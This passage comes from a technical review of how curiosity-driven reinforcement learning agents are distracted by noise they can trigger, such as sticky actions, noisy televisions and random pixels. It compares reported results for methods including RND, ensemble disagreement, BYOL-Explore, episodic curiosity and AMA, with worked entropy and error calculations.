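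*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) gives some idea of how much a noisy place harms an agent. It compared two agents in a grid with a noisy television in one room and a goal elsewhere. One used *random network distillation* (RND), which rewards an agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. The other learned only from trying to reach its goal. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, against 8% for the other agent. Neither agent was rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation, and the experiment had no version with a button, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from having to walk.

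## Whether sticky actions can also trap an agent

Researchers disagree about whether sticky actions can trap a curious agent. Mavor-Parker and colleagues write that the randomness in sticky-action games is independent of the agent's policy, so an agent "cannot trap itself" by choosing actions with random results. For this reason, they added a noisy TV to Atari games instead of relying on the standard protocol. A year later, Jarrett and colleagues called sticky actions "a source of stochastic traps" and used them for most of their Atari tests.

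### When the coin flip matters

At every frame, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues are right that the agent can't change those odds. But as with the coin-tossing button, whether this randomness can trap the agent depends on whether some actions bring more irreducible error than others, not on the source of the random draw.

Let a be the action the agent requests and b the action the game executed last. If a and b are the same, the coin makes no difference and the entropy is zero. If they differ, the game executes a with probability 0.75 and b with probability 0.25, which gives

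−0.75·log₂ 0.75 − 0.25·log₂ 0.25 = 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 bits

Since the agent can choose between the two cases, sticky actions are a form of action-dependent noise.

The value of zero depends on the forward model being able to infer which action the game executed last, which is often possible from recent frames. The 0.811 bits is an upper limit because the agent is rewarded for errors in predicting what it observes. If the character is falling and the joystick has no effect, or it is against a wall and neither action moves it, the next frame is the same either way, so the sticky-action randomness adds nothing to the prediction error at that step.

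### How much noise a policy can collect

Suppose the agent requests left and right in turn, whatever the game does. Let m be the share of frames at which the game executes the request. After such a frame, the agent asks for the other direction, so the game obeys with probability 0.75. If the game repeated the old action instead, that action is the one the agent requests next, so the game is certain to execute it. In the long run,

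m = 0.75·m + 1·(1 − m), so m = 1/1.25 = 0.8

The coin matters only in the 80% of frames that follow an executed request, so the average is 0.8 × 0.811, or about 0.65 bits per frame.

An agent that watches the screen can do better than one that alternates actions in a fixed pattern. It gets 0.811 bits at every frame by always requesting an action other than the one in progress.

With a frame skip of four, the game flips the coin up to four times per decision, but the second flip matters only if the first said "repeat", and so on. The most noise the agent can get from one decision is

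0.811 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25² + 0.25³) = 1.08 bits

This is the entropy of the delay before the new action starts. The agent gets all of it only if each possible delay leads to a different picture after the four frames.

| Policy | Bits per frame without frame skip | Bits per decision with a frame skip of four |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate two actions | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| Choose at random among 18 actions | 0.77 | 1.02 |
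| Always request an action other than the last one executed | 0.81 | 1.08 |

An untrained agent that picks actions at random already collects nearly the maximum reward from the noise. It would gain little by learning to switch actions more often, but it would lose almost all of that reward by learning to hold an action. Crossing a room often requires holding one direction for many decisions, but the noise rewards switching. An agent that keeps switching between left and right stays in roughly the same place.

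### Sticky actions compared with a television

Sticky actions produce far less entropy than the usual examples of a noisy TV. A remote control that picks one of 30 channels with equal probability produces log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits per press. Many Atari agents receive the screen as an 84-by-84 greyscale image. If every pixel takes one of 256 grey levels at random, the frame contains 84 × 84 × 8 = 56,448 bits, which is more than 50,000 times the most that sticky actions can add to a decision.

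The gap is much smaller in squared error. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a white character of 4 by 4 pixels appears on a black screen in one of two places that don't overlap, depending on the coin. Each of the 32 pixels involved has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the irreducible error is 32 × 0.1875 = 6. The same calculation gives 593 for the frame of random pixels.

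The coin flip can also determine a larger change, such as whether the character has just left the room. If half of the screen's 7,056 pixels differ by 0.5 between the two outcomes, the irreducible error is 3,528 × 0.5² × 0.1875, or about 165, but the entropy is still at most 0.81 bits.

| Illustrative source of noise | Entropy | Irreducible squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky action moves a small character | 0.81 bits | 6 |
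| Sticky action decides whether the room changes | 0.81 bits | 165 |
| Remote control with 30 fixed pictures of random pixels | 4.9 bits | about 573 |
| New random pixels at every press | 56,448 bits | 593 |

An agent that predicts pixels would therefore get about a hundred times as much reward from random frames as from jittering in an open room. For jittering in a doorway, the ratio is less than four. Sticky noise also depends on the state, and is greater where a small difference in timing changes the whole image.

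The size of the noise determines how long it can hold an agent back. In the earlier example, a button gave a reward of 1 per step, and the agent would leave it for a new room up to 33 steps away. If the button gives 0.01 instead and the room's contents are worth the same as before, staying is worth 1 and leaving is worth 79.6 × 0.99ᵈ. The agent will now walk up to 435 steps to reach the room, which takes 29 seconds of play with a frame skip of four at 60 frames per second. Weak noise traps an agent only when the agent has learned nearly everything within reach or doesn't know there is anything farther away.

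### Agents that predict encodings

These pixel figures don't carry over directly to *BYOL-Explore*, the agent that Jarrett and colleagues tested. Its reward is its error in predicting a learned encoding of the screen. The agent scales every prediction and encoding to length 1, so the squared distance between them can never exceed 4, however random the screen is.

The scaling makes a television less dominant. If the best available forecast is a vector of length 1, the irreducible error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the possible encodings. The error can't exceed 2, even for a screen of pure noise. If a sticky action leads to one of two screens with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and their encodings are perpendicular, the error is 2 − 2√(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.42, about a fifth of the maximum. Two screens with nearly identical encodings would give an error close to zero.

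BYOL-Explore also forecasts up to eight steps ahead in Atari games, and its reward for reaching an observation is the sum of the errors in all its forecasts of that observation. The agent makes these forecasts knowing which actions it requested, but not which ones the game executed. If each decision covers four frames at a stickiness of 0.25, the coin flips can add up to 8 × 1.08 = 8.6 bits of uncertainty over eight decisions. In that time, a late jump can lead to a fall and a lost life. The agent's forecast then has to allow for two very different screens, even if the first frame after the jump looked almost the same either way.

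### Montezuma's Revenge

Jarrett and colleagues compared BYOL-Explore with *BYOL-Hindsight*, a version designed to remove the unpredictable part of the error from the reward. Their main test was Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must get past traps and enemies and collect keys to open doors. They trained both agents with and without sticky actions and counted the different rooms each found across all of training. They ran each setting three times, with a different random seed each time.

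BYOL-Explore and BYOL-Hindsight explored about equally well without sticky actions. With sticky actions, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost immediately when it received only the curiosity reward, and did only slightly better when it also received game points. BYOL-Hindsight still found most of the rooms with or without game points.

The stickiness was probably lower than the recommended 0.25. Jarrett and colleagues give a value of 0.1 for Bank Heist and describe the setting in Montezuma's Revenge as similar. At 0.1, a change of action produces 0.47 bits of entropy, a little over half as much as at 0.25.

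Jarrett and colleagues also trained extra models on data from BYOL-Hindsight's play to check whether stickiness made the game less predictable. One model predicted the next encoding from the past and the agent's action, while another also received the information BYOL-Hindsight extracts about the outcome. Their errors were roughly equal in the game without sticky actions, but with sticky actions the model lacking the outcome information was clearly worse. This is good evidence that stickiness adds error that training can't remove, although Jarrett and colleagues warn that the errors depend on encodings and data that change as the agent learns.

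BYOL-Hindsight and BYOL-Explore were then trained on the ten hardest exploration games in Atari, with sticky actions. BYOL-Hindsight scored higher in the large majority of games, especially those where BYOL-Explore made no progress. But each agent was trained with only one seed per game, so a difference in any single game could be luck. And since every run used sticky actions, we can't tell how much of the difference would remain without them.

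### Harder to play or harder to predict

Sticky actions also make a game harder to play. In Montezuma's Revenge, a jump that starts a fraction of a second late can kill the character. An agent that keeps dying explores less, regardless of its reward.

Jarrett and colleagues discuss this when explaining why sticky actions reduced the number of rooms found by around 25% but game scores by around 75%. The figures appear to refer to BYOL-Hindsight. They argue that the design of its reward removes most of the effect of noise on curiosity but can't make the game easier. The agent dies more often and spends most of its time in the early rooms, so its average score falls sharply.

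The number of rooms falls less because a room counts even if the agent reaches it only once. Suppose the agent reaches a distant room in 1% of episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, it will almost certainly find the room at least once, since the chance of always missing it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. But the points in that room add only 1% of their value to the average score. Game score therefore depends on both exploration and the ability to survive, so the room count is a better measure for comparing curiosity rewards under sticky actions.

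BYOL-Hindsight also provides a rough control for difficulty, because it played the same sticky game as BYOL-Explore and found about 25% fewer rooms than it did without stickiness. If the added difficulty reduced BYOL-Explore's room count by about as much, most of its much larger loss must have come from the noise's effect on its reward. The comparison is more credible because the two agents used the same learning algorithm and most of the same networks. Still, difficulty could hurt an agent more if it is already exploring badly, and three runs are too few to measure the difference precisely.

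Difficulty also matters more in some games than in others. DQN, which has no curiosity reward, lost at most 11% of its score with sticky actions in the five games Machado and colleagues compared. None of those was a hard exploration game like Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must survive a long series of jumps before it sees anything new.

Even if noise caused most of BYOL-Explore's failure, it may not have trapped the agent. The independent pixel noise in Jarrett and colleagues' maze also held BYOL-Explore back without being a trap. Sticky actions could have a similar effect by making the curiosity reward too erratic to learn from. To show that the noise trapped the agent, we would need evidence that the agent changed its behaviour to get more of it, for example by switching actions more often. The rooms and scores that Jarrett and colleagues report don't show this.

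### Other curious agents under sticky actions

If sticky actions were a strong trap for prediction-error curiosity in general, other agents of this kind should fail too. The evidence is mixed.

Dean, Tulsiani and Gupta (2020), in *See, Hear, Explore*, tested an agent that is curious about combinations of sight and sound. A network learns to tell whether a sound belongs with a picture, and the agent receives a reward when the network classifies a real pair as mismatched. They trained the agent in 12 Atari games without using game points as a reward, and compared it with a prediction-error agent and an *ensemble disagreement* agent, which is rewarded when the predictions of several forward models differ. In the ordinary games, their agent outscored the prediction-error agent in 8 of the 12 and the disagreement agent in 9.

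They repeated the comparison with a stickiness of 0.25 and a frame skip of four. They had expected the added randomness to hinder prediction-error curiosity, but they report trends similar to those in the ordinary games. They used three seeds for the main comparison but don't say how many they used for the sticky version.

This suggests that sticky actions don't generally ruin prediction-error curiosity, but it is weak evidence about exploration. Dean and colleagues measured game score, which an agent can raise in some games while jittering. In Space Invaders, for example, moving left and right at random moments may help it dodge. Trends could also look similar across methods even if every agent's score fell.

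In a separate test, Dean and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the features that the agents predicted or compared. The agents couldn't control this noise, but it badly hurt the prediction-error agent in two of the three games tested, Asterix and Space Invaders. So enough noise may do more damage than sticky actions, even if it can't trap an agent.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) reached a less favourable result for prediction-error curiosity in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, which introduced the disagreement reward that Dean and colleagues used as a comparison. Their agent trains five forward models and is rewarded for the variance among the models' predictions. In theory, all five models learn to predict the average of a random outcome, so the reward for a coin toss disappears with training.

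In the ordinary games, disagreement did about as well as earlier curiosity methods or slightly better, and with sticky actions it outperformed them. We would expect this if the noise had interfered with the other agents' rewards, since all the agents faced the same increase in difficulty.

They describe a game that executes either the intended action or the previous one "with equal probability". Taken literally, this is a stickiness of 0.5, so each change of action produces 1 bit of entropy. With a frame skip of four, the maximum rises to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 bits per decision, about 74% more than at the recommended setting. Their results may therefore overstate the harm from the standard protocol.

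In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2020) also tested curious agents on sticky-action games. The noise badly hurt most of the existing methods they compared, but not the disagreement method or their own, whose forward model can represent several distinct outcomes instead of a single average.

The success of Bai and colleagues' method suggests that how an agent measures error matters a great deal. Their reward is an upper bound on the log loss, so on average it can't fall below the entropy of the outcome. In principle, a source of noise with enough entropy should still trap their agent. But sticky actions add at most 1.08 bits per decision at the standard setting, even when they change the whole screen. With squared error, the same randomness can produce a much larger reward.

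### How far each claim holds

The claim by Mavor-Parker and colleagues is true of the coin flip but not of its consequences. An agent can increase the noise it receives by changing its action, so the protocol does not rule out a trap. They still had a good practical reason to build a different test. A stickiness of 0.25 limits the noise to 0.81 bits per frame under any policy, whereas a researcher can make a noisy TV as random as needed to find out when an agent fails.

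Jarrett and colleagues are right that sticky actions can be a source of traps. They write that leftover noise is a problem when it is unevenly distributed across the environment, and the noise from sticky actions varies with both the action and the place. Their results in Montezuma's Revenge are also strong evidence that this noise can derail an agent rewarded for prediction error, but they don't show that the agent was seeking out the noise.

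Researchers could test whether sticky actions trap an agent by measuring how often it requests an action different from the last one executed, with and without sticky actions. They could also train an agent in a game without sticky actions but with a similar amount of noise that it can't control. If sticky actions work as a trap, the agent should switch actions more often under them than under the uncontrollable noise.

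## Which exploration methods fall for noise they can switch on

Sticky actions make a game both noisier and harder, so it is hard to tell from them which methods are drawn to noise. Between 2018 and 2024, several research groups tested this more directly by adding an action that produces noise and checking whether the agent still explores. The two more recent tests described earlier, in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), put the noise in a particular place rather than attaching it to an action.

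### A television and a remote control

Burda and colleagues tested agents in a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room farthest from the goal and earned one point for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that point alone did not find the goal in any trial, but agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

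The experiment used two versions of the curiosity reward, both based on errors in predicting an encoding of the next picture. One version took its encoding from a network with fixed random weights. The other used *inverse dynamics features*, which come from a network trained to identify the action taken between two pictures.

They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both versions, but some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The curves are averages of three runs.

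*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) describes a stronger result, in which the agent "learns to switch channels forever" instead of moving. Burda and colleagues report a long delay that some agents overcame. The point for reaching the goal probably helped, since it rewards an agent that has stumbled on the goal for going back. Burda and colleagues plot how often agents earned that point, not how often they changed the channel, so we can't tell how much of the delay the agents spent watching television.

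### Why inverse dynamics features keep the channel

Inverse dynamics features were meant to filter out noise. Clouds drifting across a game's background don't help the network infer which action the agent took, so training doesn't push it to encode them. The forward model therefore doesn't predict the clouds, and the agent gets no reward for them.

The television is different because the channel changes only when the agent takes a particular action. To infer that action, the network must detect that the picture has changed, so its encoding must distinguish between pictures. The forward model must then predict the encoding of the next, randomly chosen picture.

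Suppose there are eight equally likely pictures and the network encodes them as perpendicular vectors of length 1. The best forecast is the average of these vectors, and its squared error is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 at every press, however long the model trains. The error would be zero if all eight pictures had the same encoding, but then the network couldn't detect a change of channel.

The argument is weaker if the noise lasts for a single frame. The network then only has to detect that noise is present, so it could give every noisy frame the same encoding. But its training doesn't force it to, because the network learns to identify actions and can do that even if its encoding varies from one noisy frame to the next.

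Savinov and colleagues found a related weakness without adding any noise. They trained agents in DeepMind Lab's 3D mazes, where the standard actions include firing a gadget. The inverse dynamics agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. This appears to be the wall-marking behaviour that Savinov and Lillicrap describe.

To measure coverage, Savinov and colleagues divided the maze into cells and counted how many each agent visited, averaged over 30 runs. With no task to perform, the inverse dynamics agent scored 72, while an agent that received no reward scored 191. Without the firing action, the scores were 87 and 217, so firing was only part of the reason for the inverse dynamics agent's low coverage. Savinov and colleagues suggest that, when it could not fire, this agent stayed near walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes most of the view.

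### Random values in MiniGrid

Mavor-Parker and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in MiniGrid, the grid world where the "done" action replaces about half of the next observation with random values. They used layouts of four and six rooms and ran each method five times, with a different arrangement of rooms each time. They counted the distinct states each agent visited during training. All the agents used the same learning algorithm and gave curiosity and task rewards equal weight. They tuned each method's settings separately, using runs with and without the noise.

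The prediction-error agent visited more states than an agent with no curiosity reward when there was no noise, but it visited far fewer states with the noise than without it. RND also explored well without the noise and poorly with it. Ensemble disagreement explored more than the agent with no curiosity reward in both cases. The noise also barely affected the aleatoric mapping agent (AMA), which subtracts a forecast of the noise from its prediction error.

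Because of the error floor described earlier, the prediction-error agent kept getting a reward for "done" after everything else had become predictable. An ensemble avoids this once its models agree on a forecast, even if the forecast is always wrong.

RND fails for a different reason. It predicts the output of a fixed random network for the current observation, rather than what comes next. Each observation has one right answer, but the number of possible observations is enormous. In standard MiniGrid, the agent sees 7 by 7 squares, each described by three values, so an observation has 147 numbers. If "done" randomises 73 of these and each can take only three values, there are 3⁷³ possible results, or more than 10³⁴, so the agent will almost never see the same one twice.

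### Photographs and static in video games

Mavor-Parker and colleagues then added an action to two video games, Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, that replaces the next game frame with a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The photograph appears in greyscale, repeated to fill the screen. Meanwhile, the game carries out the first action on its list. The agents learned from curiosity rewards alone, with five runs per method.

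Without the extra action, RND and inverse dynamics features did better than curiosity based on raw pixels, but all three were vulnerable when the action was available. Ensemble disagreement resisted the noise in MiniGrid but not the photographs. AMA did much better than all of these methods.

In another Mario test, Mavor-Parker and colleagues replaced the photographs with *uniform noise*, where every pixel takes a random value from 0 to 255. All the methods except AMA failed badly, and the ensemble did considerably worse than it had with photographs.

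They measured performance by game score. In Mario, the score is the distance the agent covers, which is a reasonable measure of exploration. In Space Invaders, the score depends on shooting and staying alive, and an agent that keeps looking at photographs gives up control of its ship. A low score in Space Invaders shows that the agent played badly, but it could have several causes.

Curves can also fall for reasons unrelated to noise. In Mario, scores eventually dropped for all the curiosity methods that Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained for longer, probably because the agents had explored much of the game and had no reason to go back. Evidence for a trap therefore has to come from comparing runs with and without the noise action.

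### The same pixels with and without a switch

None of these experiments compares noise that the agent controls with similar noise that it can't control. The maze built by Jarrett and colleagues comes closest. The agent starts in the top right corner, and its route leads past four blocks, each with a marker behind it. The score is the number of markers the agent touches in a 500-step episode. In the last part of the maze, two coins appear in random places. The agent receives only a curiosity reward, and each result comes from three runs.

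| Version of the maze | BYOL-Explore | RND |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Reaches all four markers | Reaches all four, then loses interest |
| Blocks move at random | Gets little further than the first two | Explores the whole maze |
| Random pixels in 25% of frames | Does worse | Does worse |
| Random pixels whenever the agent does nothing | Chooses the noise action endlessly | Suffers greatly |

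BYOL-Hindsight explored the whole maze in every case.

The difference between the two methods is clearest in the results with moving blocks. BYOL-Explore predicts what comes next, and it can't predict which way a block will move. RND only has to learn what the maze looks like with each block in each position. The agent sees only a small part of the maze at once, and each block moves along a single line, so RND has few different views to learn. Once it has learned them, its reward disappears, even though the blocks move as unpredictably as before.

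That advantage disappears with random pixels because nearly every noisy frame is new. When the pixels appear in a quarter of the frames regardless of what the agent does, both methods explore less because the noise outweighs everything else in the maze.

When the agent can switch the noisy pixels on, BYOL-Explore stops exploring almost at once. Let v be the irreducible error that a noisy frame adds. With independent noise, every action adds 0.25v on average, so no action has an advantage. With the switch, doing nothing adds v, while moving adds none. Jarrett and colleagues report that the agent behaves accordingly, selecting the noise action endlessly. The tests with sticky actions lacked this kind of direct evidence.

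RND probably chose the noise action often as well. In this version of the maze, an agent that keeps moving sees no noise, so RND could have had a cleaner view than it did with independent noise. Jarrett and colleagues say RND did poorly because it was no longer guaranteed a clean view 75% of the time, but it could lose those clean frames only by choosing to do nothing.

The two conditions differ in the amount of noise as well as in whether the agent controls it, so some of the extra harm could come from the amount. An agent that always does nothing sees random pixels in every frame, four times as often as with independent noise. To separate the two effects, a researcher could record when the noise appears for a trapped agent and play it back at the same times to an agent that can't control it. If the second agent explored more, that would show that control mattered.

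### Noise that builds up on the screen

Jarrett and colleagues also designed a harder test for Montezuma's Revenge, called "persistive noise". They add a layer of noise to the 84-by-84-pixel screen, and the layer carries over from one frame to the next. After each action, every pixel in the layer gets randomly brighter or darker, by at most 1 grey level for half of the actions and by up to 11 levels for the other half. The layer's values wrap around at 50, so the noise never hides the game completely.

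Here the agent can't avoid noise, but it can choose how much to receive. Leaving aside pixels that wrap around, if each pixel always moves by the full step, the variance of the change is 1 for the quieter actions and 121 for the noisier ones. If the pixel can also take any whole-number step in between, the variances are 0.67 and 44, a ratio of 66.

The layer is also hard for a learned encoding to ignore. Earlier tests often put pixel noise in a separate part of the input or sampled it independently at each step, and Jarrett and colleagues argue that a network can, in principle, learn to ignore either kind. In their version, the noise shares pixels with the game, and the current layer helps predict the next one.

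BYOL-Explore did much worse with this noise than without it, in both rooms found and game score. BYOL-Hindsight was more resilient. Each result is based on three runs. Jarrett and colleagues did not run a version where all actions produced the same noise, and they don't report which actions the agents preferred. The experiment therefore shows that BYOL-Explore performs worse with this noise, but not that the agent was choosing the noisier actions.

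### When the supply of new pictures runs out

For methods that reward unfamiliar observations, the number of different pictures matters more than whether the agent can predict the next one. Suppose a television has N equally likely pictures, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when it sees a picture for the first time and nothing after that. After k presses, the chance that the next picture is new is

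(1 − 1/N)ᵏ

The table gives this chance for a remote control with 30 channels, for the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, and for uniform noise, where the supply is practically endless.

| Presses so far | 30 pictures | 50,000 pictures | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 14% | 100% |

The agent soon runs out of rewards from 30 pictures but never from uniform noise, so a method can pass a test with a small set of channels and fail when every press shows static.

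*Visit counts* behave in much the same way. A typical method gives a reward of 1/√n for the nth visit to an observation. After 10,000 presses, the next press earns a reward of about 0.05 with 30 pictures, about 0.94 with 50,000 and 1 with uniform noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite an earlier study by Raileanu and Rocktäschel in which agents that used counts reliably avoided noise in MiniGrid. We shouldn't expect that result to hold if the agent counts whole observations and the noise never repeats.

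RND measures novelty less exactly than a count does. Its predictor must train on a picture repeatedly before its error disappears, but it may also do better on new pictures that resemble old ones. This matters for the photographs because there are few enough for an agent to see them all. Mavor-Parker and colleagues list 128 parallel copies of the game in their settings, so an agent that pressed the button at every step in every copy would draw 50,000 photographs in fewer than 400 steps. A trapped agent would therefore see most of the photographs many times during training.

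So the number of photographs can't fully explain why RND failed with them. The photographs probably also took a long time to learn because they differ so much. Training the predictor on one game screen helps it with others from the same game, because they share most of their pixels. Training it on a photograph of a frog helps little with a photograph of a truck, and may undo some of what it has already learned. Mavor-Parker and colleagues don't test this explanation, but call for more work on why popular methods fail.

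### Memories that last for one episode

Savinov and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by rewarding observations that take effort to reach. Their agent keeps a memory of up to 200 observations, which it clears at the end of each episode. A separate network estimates whether the agent could have got from any of these to the current observation within a few actions. If not, the agent receives a bonus and stores the current observation.

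The bonus is

b = α(β − C)

where C is close to 1 if the observation is easy to reach from memory and close to 0 if it is not. The weight α sets the size of the bonus, and Savinov and colleagues set β to 0.5 for episodes of fixed length. A new place therefore gives about +0.5α, and a familiar one about −0.5α. A new television channel should count as familiar, because the agent is only one action away from where it was before.

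This works only if the network recognises that the two pictures are one action apart. An agent with a simpler memory, rewarded for any picture that didn't match a stored one, would be easy to trap. In an episode of 1,800 decisions, it could collect 30 bonuses from a television with 30 channels and up to 1,800 from one that shows static. Because its memory is cleared after each episode, it could collect those bonuses again in the next one, whereas a bonus based on permanent visit counts would keep falling.

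Savinov and colleagues tested their own method with a television that covered a quarter of the agent's view. In three versions, an action made the television show an image from a set of 3, 10 or 30. The other two showed noise, which depended on an action in one of them. Agents earned 10 points each time they reached the goal. The table gives average scores over 30 runs.

| Agent | No television | 3 images | 10 images | 30 images | Noise | Noise with an action |
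|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curiosity | 27.0 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| Inverse dynamics features | 23.8 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Episodic memory, comparison network trained in advance | 26.2 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Episodic memory, comparison network trained during play | 41.6 | 24.3 | 26.6 | 18.5 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
| Rewarded for visiting new cells of the maze | 56.7 | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

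The television lowered every agent's score, including that of the agent with no curiosity, so distraction can't explain the whole loss. The television also hid part of the view. The fairest comparison is between agents facing the same television. In that comparison, agents with either version of episodic memory always scored higher than the agent with no curiosity, and agents using inverse dynamics features always scored lower.

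The television still affected the memory-based agents. With the network trained in advance, the score fell from 19.8 with 3 images to 13.1 with 30. The agent rewarded for new cells scored about the same in both cases, as expected, since a television can't create new cells. More images probably made it harder for the network to recognise that two images were one action apart. But the agent with no curiosity also scored lower with 30 images, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

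Both memory-based agents also did worse when the noise depended on an action. The version trained during play dropped 33%, from 28.2 to 18.9, while the agent with no curiosity dropped 16%. This is consistent with a trap, although Savinov and colleagues don't report how often the agents used the action.

The inverse dynamics agent scored almost the same with both kinds of noise. It was 34% behind the agent with no curiosity when the noise did not depend on an action, and 22% behind when it did. Its weakness in this experiment wasn't limited to noise it could switch on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inverse dynamics features filter out noise the agent can't affect.

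### Why an ensemble may keep disagreeing

The models in an ensemble only have to agree on the average of the possible pictures, even if no picture ever repeats, which makes the ensemble's failure in the video games harder to explain. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty breaks down when the trap contains many new states.

One possible reason is that the noise action gives the models input they have never seen. The agent's current observation becomes a photograph or a screen of static, and each model has to predict what follows from it. Their predictions may differ, just as they would in an unexplored part of the game. The noise in MiniGrid changes only about half of the observation, so the models still have some familiar input.

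The models may also need a long time to agree on the average. If each model estimates it from its own sample of n noisy frames, and the noise has a total variance of c, the variance among the estimates is about c/n. For uniform noise on an 84-by-84 screen with pixel values from 0 to 1, c is 593, so the variance among the estimates is about 6 after 100 frames and 0.06 after 10,000.

In this calculation, the disagreement eventually disappears. But a neural network usually keeps adjusting to its latest examples, so it behaves more like a moving average than an average of everything it has seen. If a model moves its forecast a fraction η of the way towards each new frame, the variance of the forecast settles at

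c·η / (2 − η)

At η = 0.01, this is about 3 for uniform noise. If the models train on different frames, their disagreement will stay near that value, and the agent will keep being rewarded for the noise. The disagreement also grows with the variance of the noise, which could help explain why uniform noise did more damage than photographs.

If all the models train on the same frames in the same order, they will share much of this movement, and their disagreement will be smaller. But they can then converge on the same outputs too early, which Jarrett and colleagues note often happens in ensembles. The agent then loses its reward for places it hasn't finished learning about.

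### How the claims of robustness compare

Researchers originally presented both RND and ensemble disagreement as ways to avoid noise. According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, the remote-control experiment motivated RND, which does not need to predict what happens next. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta expected the models in an ensemble to stop disagreeing about random outcomes.

These arguments are sound in theory, but they hold only if the networks finish learning. RND must learn every picture the noise can produce, or enough of them to predict the rest. The members of an ensemble must come to agree on a forecast for every input, including inputs that are themselves noise. In their comparison of methods, Jarrett and colleagues list RND as able to handle action-dependent noise, but they add in the text that it can still get stuck if the noise is too varied to learn, as happened in their maze.

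*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods with unlimited noise in a 3D maze, where the agent had to find a red box. The agent could turn left or right, move forward or watch a television that it carried. Each time it watched, it saw a new image of white noise. Finding the box earned one point, and each method had five runs of 4 million training steps.

| Test | Noise from the action | RND | Ensemble disagreement |
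|---|---|---|---|
| Mavor-Parker and colleagues, MiniGrid | Random values in half of the observation | Explored poorly | Kept its advantage |
| Mavor-Parker and colleagues, video games | Photographs | Failed | Failed |
| Mavor-Parker and colleagues, Mario | Uniform noise | Failed | Failed, and did worse than with photographs |
| Jarrett and colleagues, maze | Random pixels | Explored poorly | Not reported |
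| Le and colleagues, maze | White noise | Did not beat an agent with no curiosity | Did not beat an agent with no curiosity |

An agent with no curiosity reward scored about 0.85 in Le and colleagues' maze. Only RND with an added memory of past prediction errors beat it, scoring about 0.9. Le and colleagues say this memory improved on plain RND by around 25%, which implies that plain RND scored about 0.7.

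That is a much milder failure than BYOL-Explore's in Jarrett and colleagues' maze. The plain RND agent still found the box in most episodes, even though it could watch new static at any moment. The difference in task reward probably matters. Le and colleagues' agent received a point for finding the box, and the agent with no curiosity found it often enough to learn the task. BYOL-Explore received no task reward, so its only alternative to watching the noise was exploring the rest of the maze, and the reward for that fell as the agent learned the maze.

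## Rewards designed to ignore noise the agent triggers

RND and ensemble disagreement stop rewarding noise only once their networks have finished learning about it, and static that never repeats can delay that indefinitely. Several methods therefore try to remove the noise from the reward itself. AMA predicts the size of its unavoidable error and subtracts it. BYOL-Hindsight uses the outcome once it is known, and rewards the agent only for what its model still can't explain. Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM) rewards the agent for reductions in the error, regardless of the error's size.

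### Subtracting a forecast of the noise

AMA's forward model takes the current state and action, like any other, but it makes two forecasts. The network's early layers extract features that both forecasts share, and it then splits into two "heads". One head outputs the expected next state, μ̂. The other outputs a variance for each component of the state, such as each pixel, which estimates how widely the outcome will scatter around μ̂. These variances form a diagonal matrix Σ̂, and their sum is its trace, Tr(Σ̂). The reward is

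intrinsic reward = ‖s′ − μ̂‖² − η·Tr(Σ̂)

where s′ is the actual next state. The first term is the ordinary prediction error, and η sets how heavily the forecast of the noise counts against it.

Nobody tells the network which transitions are random, so it has to learn the variances from its own errors. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train both heads together with a loss adapted from Kendall and Gal's work on computer vision:

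loss = (s′ − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (s′ − μ̂) + λ·log det Σ̂

Because Σ̂ is diagonal, this is a sum over components. A component with predicted variance u contributes its squared error divided by u, plus λ·log u. Predicting a larger variance shrinks the first term but increases the second. The weight λ controls how strongly the second term penalizes large variances, so a small λ makes the network predict them more readily.

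In the handwritten-digit experiment, where a random digit followed every 1, AMA's network learned to predict a high variance across most of the second image. AMA's reward for the random transitions then fell to the level of its reward for the predictable ones.

### How much reward is left

The loss determines how much noise the reward removes. Take one component with true variance v, and suppose the mean head already forecasts its average correctly. The expected loss is

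v/u + λ·log u

Its slope with respect to u is −v/u² + λ/u, which is negative when u is below v/λ and positive when u is above it. The loss is therefore lowest at u = v/λ. Putting this value into the reward gives an average of

v − η·v/λ = v(1 − η/λ)

The noise cancels exactly if η = λ. If η is smaller than λ, the agent still gets a reward for noise, and if η is larger, noise reduces its reward.

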